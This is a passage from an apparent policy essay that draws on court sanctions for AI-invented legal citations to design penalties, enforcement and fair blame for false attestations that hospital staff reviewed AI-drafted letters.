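The largest payment was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case of Couvrette v Wisnovsky. The court charged $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, which came to $15,500. The rest was the other side's legal fees. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) also lists penalties heavier than fines. A federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months, and a court in Mississippi barred two lawyers from its district for two years.

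As with Entrust, how the lawyers responded often mattered more than the original fault. One of the immigration lawyers told the court three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible. The court tied the suspension to this lack of candour. In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the judge called a "coverup". An attestation scheme should likewise punish a hospital much less for a false attestation that it reports itself, because otherwise its managers will learn to keep quiet.

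### Whether the filings have fallen

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. At that pace, the quarter would end with about 200, although some decisions reach the collection late.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools rather than the penalties. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent fall in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.1, but newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

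Some errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. An opponent can discover in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

The fall isn't universal either. A British count of confirmed and suspected cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

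According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), courts raised their sanctions after finding that lighter ones had not deterred lawyers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised to stop citing invented cases and cited more of them in the next sentence.

Some of these lawyers were careless but did not intend to deceive. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed the result was accurate and filed it without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A larger fine would not have deterred him, because he believed the errors had been fixed, but it might have made his colleagues more careful.

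### Whether the reviewer or the attester should pay

After one false filing in Utah, the law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared it, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). A hospital could likewise dismiss a pharmacist and leave the quota of 400 letters a day in place.

Courts have mostly refused to let lawyers shift blame to their subordinates. When a court-appointed lawyer in Farris said he had relied on "staff" to supervise an AI tool, the appeals court removed him and denied him payment for the appeal. In Wadsworth v Walmart, the judge fined the lawyer who drafted the false filing $3,000 and two others $1,000 each for signing it without reading it.

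Time pressure sometimes counts in a signer's favour. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct, but the judge spared one of them a $3,000 sanction. That lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Courts are less consistent about sanctioning law firms. In Lacey v State Farm, two firms had to pay a combined $31,100, and no individual lawyer had to pay anything. In Johnson v Dunn, the court publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, but did not sanction their firm.

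The comparison with lawyers is limited because lawyers have more power over what they sign. A lawyer who signs a brief can usually refuse to file it or ask the court for more time, while a hospital pharmacist has to answer to a manager and keep up with a queue. If the person who signs is always the one penalised, the hospital saves money on every skipped review and loses only a replaceable employee when someone finds out.

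The quota can help decide who is responsible. No pharmacist could properly check 400 letters in a day, so the hospital should pay for false attestations under that quota. If the quota was 60 letters, which take five hours to check, and the pharmacist signed them all in ten minutes, the pharmacist chose not to check them properly. The hospital should still pay something, because it could have seen this in its own log.

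The pharmacist also needs a safe way to refuse to attest. Debby Day's bosses at Cigna put her on a performance plan while she was finding real mistakes. Unless the scheme forbids such treatment and somebody enforces the ban, a reviewer may reasonably fear being punished for working slowly more than a distant penalty for a false attestation.

### What a skipped review should cost

The penalty needed to deter skipped reviews depends mostly on how likely they are to be discovered. If skipping a review saves a hospital *s* dollars and the chance of discovery is *e*, the hospital loses money on average by skipping it when the penalty exceeds *s*/*e*.

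Suppose the saving from skipping a review, *s*, is $20. If an auditor rechecks 1% of outputs at random and 5% of outputs are flawed, the probability of detecting a skipped review is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. To deter skipping, the penalty must exceed $20/0.0005 = $40,000. With a penalty of $3,000, the median payment in the US lawyer cases, the hospital would pay an average of $1.50 per skipped review.

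If planted errors make up 2% of the queue instead, someone who approves everything unread has a 2% chance of approving one each time, so a penalty above $1,000 is enough. The 20 extra reviews per 1,000 outputs cost $400 at the same price, and somebody has to write the planted errors.

Both calculations assume the following:

- The auditor recognises every flaw in a rechecked output.
- A reviewer who had read the output would have caught the flaw.
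- Nobody can tell the planted errors from the real ones.
- The hospital pays every penalty.
- Its managers know the odds and weigh them coolly.

The table shows what happens when one condition changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Penalty needed with 1% rechecked | Penalty needed with 2% planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| A careful reviewer catches only 80% of flaws | $50,000 | $1,250 |
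| Reviewers recognise half of the planted errors | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| The hospital pays only half of the penalties | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Only 0.5% of outputs are flawed | $400,000 | $1,000 |

The last row matters most as AI systems improve. Rechecks find fewer flaws, so the penalty has to grow tenfold, while planted errors work as well as before.

Penalties can be hard to collect. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A small review firm that owes $400,000 may close without paying. The scheme could require each attester to deposit money in advance to cover penalties.

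The second row raises a fairness problem. A careful pharmacist who reviews 96 letters will encounter about two planted errors a day and miss one every two or three days. At $1,250 per miss, the fines would average $480 a day, even though the pharmacist is doing the job well.

Acting on a pattern, such as five planted errors missed in a row, would be fairer. Someone who never reads the letters will miss five after about 250 letters. By then the hospital will have saved $5,000, so the penalty has to exceed that. A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors would have such a run about once in 195,000 letters, or roughly every nine working years. Even then, the run should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic fine.

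This rule is less effective at deterring someone who reads a random half of the letters. They would get through about 1,480 letters before missing five in a row, and would have skipped about 740 reviews worth almost $15,000. The penalty must be at least that high, or the auditor must also check the overall catch rate.

Managers who don't expect to be caught won't do this arithmetic. The hospital should therefore tell them about every exposed case, including small ones, so that they can see the real odds of getting caught.

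### Who could remove an attester

A browser maker can remove a certificate authority from trust without going to court or collecting a fine, because its software checks every certificate and can start refusing the ones that authority issued. To penalise false attestations of human review in the same way, an enforcer would need similar control over which attestations people's software accepts.

Courts don't have this control outside their own cases. They can have a pharmacist questioned under oath, as homeowners' lawyers questioned the robo-signers, but only after someone suspects something and sues. Judges act quickly against invented citations partly because they read the briefs themselves.

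Professional bodies can penalise individuals. In 2026 a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A pharmacists' regulator could end a dishonest reviewer's career, but it may have no authority over the manager who set the reviewer's quota.

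An insurer has money at stake and could refuse to cover a hospital that won't share its planted-error results. It has less reason to publish what it learns, and it might accept a careless hospital that pays a higher premium.

A large buyer is the closest equivalent to a browser maker. A national health service, for example, could keep a list of accepted attesters and have its doctors' software warn about new letters from anyone it removes. But the buyer also pays for the reviews, so it benefits when they are cheap. A health regulator should therefore set the minimum standard, publish the evidence in each case and hear appeals, while the buyer runs the list.

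The buyer also has to be able to do without any attester it might remove. If one firm reviews half of the country's hospital letters, removing it would leave doctors with thousands of unreviewed letters a day, and the buyer would probably settle for another improvement plan. Before any firm grows that large, the buyer should cap each firm's share at a level the other firms could take over within a few weeks.
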